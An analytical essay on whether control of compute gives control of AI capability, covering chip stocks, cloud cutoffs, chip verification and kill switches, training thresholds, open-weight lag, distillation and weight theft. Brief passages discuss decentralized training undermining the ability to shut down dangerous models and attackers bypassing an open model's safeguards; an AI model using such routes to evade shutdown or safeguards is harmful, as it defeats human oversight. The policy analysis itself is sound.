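Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's standard count and its median estimate for smuggled chips. A training run on the scale of Grok 4's would need less than a tenth of that stock for three months. China therefore has enough compute for a very large run, but it is spread across many companies and sites, and much of it is serving users. Moonshot would have to outbid companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance for chips or persuade them to rent out theirs.

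Domestic production adds to the stock, though slowly by American standards. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026. Each has about 79 percent of an H100's speed:

600,000 × 0.79 = 474,000 H100-equivalents.

Google's supplier Broadcom shipped more than four times as much compute in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei's plan may also have been too high or too low. In mid-2025 a senior US export official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a figure that other analysts considered too low.

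Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced factory equipment for SMIC, and export controls restrict both. Chinese memory makers are trying to supply the memory. If they succeed, withholding foreign chips will matter less, but SMIC will still need much more capacity to catch up with TSMC.

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in these totals. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate is nearly three times Huawei's planned output for 2026. At the high end, smuggling would have supplied more compute than Chinese companies owned legally.

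### When a cloud provider cuts off a customer

A cloud provider can withhold compute much faster than a government that restricts exports. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft said its terms didn't allow mass surveillance of civilians, reviewed its business records, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

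Microsoft didn't need a court order or a new law to withhold service. But it learned of the suspected use from journalists, and it said it had not looked at the customer's data during its review. Providers know how many chips a customer rents and how much the customer pays, but they often don't know what the chips are used for.

The suspension was also partial, since Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A suspension may do little more than delay a customer that can find enough capacity elsewhere.

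A frontier developer that lost its cloud provider could quickly copy its model to another one, but it would struggle to replace the chips. Anthropic would have this problem if it lost Amazon's Indiana campus. Smaller customers can find substitutes more easily, so cloud providers have the most power over the developers that need the most compute.

### Electricity, permits and finance

Chips in a warehouse can't train anything. At Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts for a GB200 and its share of the equipment around it, one gigawatt supports:

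1 billion watts ÷ 2,090 watts = about 478,000 GB200s

478,000 × 2.53 = 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

A utility that refuses a one-gigawatt connection withholds about as much compute as all Chinese companies combined owned at the end of 2025, by the standard count. The developer can usually look for another site, so the refusal delays the project rather than stopping it. The developer can also generate its own power, but that requires other permissions. For example, xAI had to get an air permit from the county health department for the gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis.

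Grid operators can sometimes interrupt compute that is already running. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centers that draw 75 megawatts or more, to be able to disconnect when the grid is short of power. An interruption may last only hours, and a site with its own generators can keep working.

Lenders have less control over existing chips. They can refuse to finance a new site, and many AI cloud companies depend on loans. CoreWeave, for example, raised $7.5 billion in 2024 with its GPUs as collateral. But a lender that seizes chips after a default wants income from them, so it will normally find a new operator or customer instead of switching them off. The renter may lose access, but the world's total compute stays the same.

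### Checking chips after the sale

Once a chip leaves the factory, its maker often doesn't know where it is. Proposals for location verification, such as the Chip Security Act, would change that. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

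greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive early.

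Slow networks make this method's estimate less precise, and someone who extracts a chip's secret key could use it to respond from another place. A smuggled chip can also fail to respond at all. That would alert the authorities to a missing chip, but it wouldn't tell them where the chip went or stop it from working.

Other proposals would give someone the power to stop a chip from working. A chip could require a fresh digital license every few months and slow down or shut off without one. This would extend control from new sales to chips already running. Nvidia opposes such mechanisms and argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Buyers who suspect a hidden switch have a strong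 reason to choose Huawei's chips instead.

A milder proposal would limit fast communication to a fixed group of chips. The group could run a finished model but couldn't join a large training cluster. Low-communication training weakens this idea because it needs fast links only among the chips that hold one copy of a model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 16,000 GB and fits on 128 B200s with 144 GB of usable memory each. Regulators would have to set the limit well below 128 chips to prevent such training, and that could rule out the most efficient ways of serving large models.

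## Does control of compute give control of AI capability?

Governments and companies that withhold compute usually want to withhold something else, namely what AI models can do. The case that one gives control of the other rests on four premises:

1. A frontier model needs a very large amount of compute.
2. That compute sits in a few large, visible facilities.
3. A few companies and governments can grant or refuse access to it.
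4. Anyone they refuse can't get the same capability another way.

If all four hold, whoever controls compute decides who has frontier AI.

Policy researchers call the use of compute to steer AI development compute governance. The best-known case for it comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into a model because it has four properties. It is detectable, since large clusters need a lot of space and power. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others off it. It is quantifiable, since anyone can count chips and look up their speed. And a highly concentrated supply chain produces it. They rate every alternative below compute on excludability, and give these ratings for the other three properties:

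| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. By contrast, when one person uses a chip's capacity, less is left for everyone else.

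Sastry and colleagues write that compute alone doesn't determine AI capabilities, and that some specialized systems, such as military ones, could be dangerous even with little compute.

### Does a frontier model need so much compute?

Compute used in the largest training runs has grown rapidly since 2010, and the developers who spend the most on it have generally had the best models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments rather than the final training run, so the compute used in that run understates how much was needed to develop the model.

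But the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with two functions:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(dollars)).

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. The operations that a dollar buys have doubled about every two years. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together:

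yearly gain = 2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) = 1.41 × 2.52 = about 3.6.

That is a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet fell by a factor of 200, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues reply that cheaper training also helps those with the most compute. Suppose one laboratory spends $1 billion on a model and another spends $100 million. With a 3.6-fold yearly gain, the smaller laboratory could match the larger one's current model after about 22 months. They call this the access effect. But by then the larger laboratory could also get ten times as much from its $1 billion, which they call the performance effect. The smaller laboratory therefore catches up only with older models. In practice, the largest developers also raise their spending faster than others.

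The reply is weaker where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute can barely improve them. Some dangerous uses may also have a ceiling. If a model is already good enough for a certain kind of attack, an attacker gains little from a better one.

Recent followers have also needed far less than 22 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi's training took about an eleventh as many operations as GPT-5's, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Efficiency may have improved faster for language models than for image classifiers, and followers can also learn from the leaders.

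Epoch AI considers it unlikely that such a follower could take the lead. DeepSeek and others with little compute have produced important new methods, but testing a method at scale takes compute, and some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Followers can copy the leaders' ideas. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But the leaders can also copy followers' ideas, and a new training run takes perhaps three months, which gives the leaders time to advance further.

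### The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models need oversight, without forbidding training above their thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

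Assuming that H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed and cost $25,000 each, the two thresholds correspond to these amounts of hardware:

| | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Cost of the chips | $81 million | $810 million |
| Time on all of Colossus 2 | 5 hours | 2 days |

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a fixed compute threshold is likely to miss risky models because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning can all improve a model with little or no extra training compute, as longer reasoning did for Qwen3.8 27B.

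Epoch AI's later estimates support her:

| Model | Release | Training operations | Capabilities Index | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

The European threshold covers GPT-4, by far the weakest of the four, but not Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, falls 3 percent short of the threshold, well within the error of such estimates. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for compute to track capability closely.

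The best defense of thresholds is that they are only a first filter. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold on other grounds. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. If algorithms keep halving the operations needed every nine months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years.

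### Can governments see the compute?

Large training sites are easy to detect. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew dozens of megawatts, and Colossus 2 now has more than 1,200 megawatts. But finding a data center doesn't reveal which models it trains. To learn that, a government needs the data center's owner to monitor and report what customers do, which raises privacy concerns.

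Training could also spread across more sites and chip owners. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two developments that policy debates often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organization coordinates a run over several distant sites, as described above. In decentralized training, a community supplies the chips and no central organization coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues also warn that the low-communication methods behind both could make compute rules easier to evade.

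Multi-site training makes each site smaller but leaves the number of owners about the same. The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the news site Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting compute spread across multiple locations. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and that cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of compute. Connecting many small sites would take major fiber construction, which is also visible.

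Decentralized training is a more basic challenge, because a network without a central operator has nobody whom a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues say this could undermine "shutdownability", the option of halting a dangerous model's training or use. In mid-2025 they found no fully decentralized training network. They also counted about $145 million in venture funding for start-ups in the field, enough to buy 5,800 H100s, whose combined computing power would equal 0.4 percent of that at Colossus 2. Training over the internet is still far from the frontier, and they expect the largest companies to adopt any useful method it produces.

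Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines, so it could reduce the need for giant sites and new fiber. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that researchers don't yet understand this kind of training as well as ordinary pre-training. There is therefore strong evidence that governments can find today's large owners of compute, but weaker evidence that they can tell what those owners' customers are training.

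### Can suppliers refuse it?

A developer needs only one supplier to say yes, while a refusal works only if every supplier joins in. Suppose five cloud companies could each meet a developer's needs, and each independently refuses with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that all five refuse is:

0.8⁵ = 33 percent.

The developer gets its compute two times out of three, even though every supplier is likely to refuse.

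Customers who are refused compute can look for it elsewhere, and some have. The Israeli unit that lost some of Microsoft's services reportedly planned to move to Amazon. Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's chips trained models in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Contracts also limit a supplier's ability to refuse service. A cloud company that withdraws capacity it has sold under a multi-year contract may owe damages, and its other customers would have reason to worry about their own contracts.

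A government can overcome the coordination problem by requiring all suppliers under its authority to refuse together, as the US rule of November 2026 does for large rentals to Chinese companies. It can also act further up the supply chain, where ASML and TSMC have few or no rivals. Because a government can overrule their decisions, the companies that own compute don't fully control it.

No single government controls the whole compute supply chain. The Netherlands has authority over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC's main factories, and the United States over most of the large data centers, while China is building its own supply. Governments can also change their minds. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), experts criticize Washington for deciding on access to advanced models "on the fly". Governments do have control over compute, but they share it, and it is strongest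 when the United States and its allies agree.

### How far behind are open weights?

Someone without the compute to train a frontier model can download one that someone else has trained, but they get it later. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average delay was four months. A stricter comparison, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, gives six months.

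*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to measure how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in early November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

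Both measures probably understate the delay. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't optimize for, and the leading companies don't release all their best models.

The delay also varies by skill. Several groups have measured it for cyberattacks, where it matters most for security. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the delay at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure in October with Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3.

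| Measure | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter test |
| General ability, Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber index, Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures can understate the gap on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's engine. Kimi K3 beat the earlier GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. On general ability, Raschka puts it only 95 days behind at launch.

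Open models are already useful substitutes for closed models in ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion.

Open weights let others use a model without training it themselves, but its developer still needs the compute to train it. At the speed assumed above, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have needed about 1,900 H100s for 90 days. People who rely on open models also depend on companies' willingness to publish them, which can change. Epoch AI notes that Baidu began releasing open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba and Meta showed signs of moving away from open releases.

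### Distillation and theft

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

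The distillation step itself needs very little compute. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. For a student with 32 billion parameters:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion = 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

Eight H100s could do this in about three days, but distillation improves an existing model, and training that model took far more compute. The student here, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took around 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

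Distillation also works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics contest. Its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and its student with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. That would explain how followers stay close without taking the lead.

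American developers also benefit from Chinese models. Some prominent ones build products on them, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so that model's developer can limit distillation by restricting access. The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests that such restrictions work to some extent. They are a way to control AI capability without withholding chips.

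Stealing a model's weights would give someone the original model instead of an imitation. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and copying them leaves the owner's version untouched. In 2023 an unknown person posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Many people already had that model, so the leak is weak evidence of how well companies protect their most valuable ones. But with one successful theft, someone could get a model without needing the compute to train it, though they would still need chips to run it widely or to train a successor.

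### Four kinds of control

The premises fail to different degrees, so it helps to ask what exactly someone wants to control:

| Aim | Control from compute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is first | Strong | Leading takes the most compute, and followers rely partly on the leaders' work |
| Decide who follows, and when | Limited | Efficiency gains, open weights and distillation reduce what a follower needs |
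| Limit how widely a model runs | Strong | Every copy needs chips for as long as it runs |
| Recall a released model | Almost none | Downloaded weights keep working without their developer |

Controlling who gets a capability first can be valuable even if the lead lasts only months. Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the same paper reported that the openly available GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that attackers could easily bypass its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, but a US government assessment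 also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

Control of chips can limit how widely a model is used, because serving many users takes many chips. In the 64-chip setup for DeepSeek-R1 described above, each B200 could hold 235 simultaneous conversations, so a million would need about 4,300 B200s, which cost $130 million to $170 million. Kryś and colleagues therefore argue that publishing a model isn't the same as spreading its capabilities widely.

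But a single harmful use can be cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Control over large clusters can prevent someone from running a million copies of a model, but they could still run a single copy.

### A government that wants a pause

A legally binding US order against training more capable models could stop most of the biggest runs, because about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, including the largest sites. The government would have to check what the data centers were doing, since their size alone doesn't show this. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal to require several parties to approve a risky training run.

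The pause would not bind China, whose companies already have enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's if they pooled them. Open models are three to six months behind, so Chinese developers might match the paused American models within a year. They could take longer, because a chip shortage would slow them and American models would no longer give them better answers to learn from. The pause would be much stronger if China joined, because the United States and China have about 82 percent of the compute sold since 2022.

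A joint pause on large training runs could give the two governments time, but they would need other rules to make it last. Existing models would stay in use, and researchers could keep improving algorithms with small experiments. If algorithms improved at the ImageNet rate for a year, the same chips could do the work of 2.5 times as many when training resumed. A compute threshold fixed at the start of the pause would also allow more capable models each year.

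### A laboratory that loses its cloud

Suppose Amazon cut Anthropic off from its Indiana campus at the end of 2025, when the campus held some 40 percent of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic would keep its staff, its methods and any copies of its weights stored elsewhere. It would have to divide its remaining compute between serving customers and developing new models. If it cut both equally, work limited by compute would take longer:

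1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as long.

A project planned for six months would take ten. That four-month delay is about as long as the best closed models' lead over open ones, so Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier while keeping all the capability it already had.

The break would also hurt Amazon, since the two companies depend on each other. In a year when chips are scarce, a cloud company could still change which developer leads, but it couldn't stop the capability from being developed, because rival laboratories would continue working on it.

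### A person with downloaded weights

A person who has stored Qwen3.8 27B, a 15 GB file, on a gaming PC can use it without anyone's permission. Even if Alibaba withdrew the model, the United States banned it and every cloud company closed the person's account, the PC would still produce up to 123 tokens per second. AISI points out that developers of open models permanently lose the ability to monitor users, update safeguards or withdraw the model. Withholding compute could only stop the person from getting better hardware.

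Users of the largest open models depend more on cloud companies. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,500 GB at 4 bits, which would fill the usable memory of 11 B200s. A user would rent two servers with eight B200s each, for about $100 an hour at the price Covenant AI's contributors faced. If one cloud company refused, the user could take the same file to any other provider with 16 suitable chips. Someone who wanted to serve a million people would have far fewer providers to choose from.
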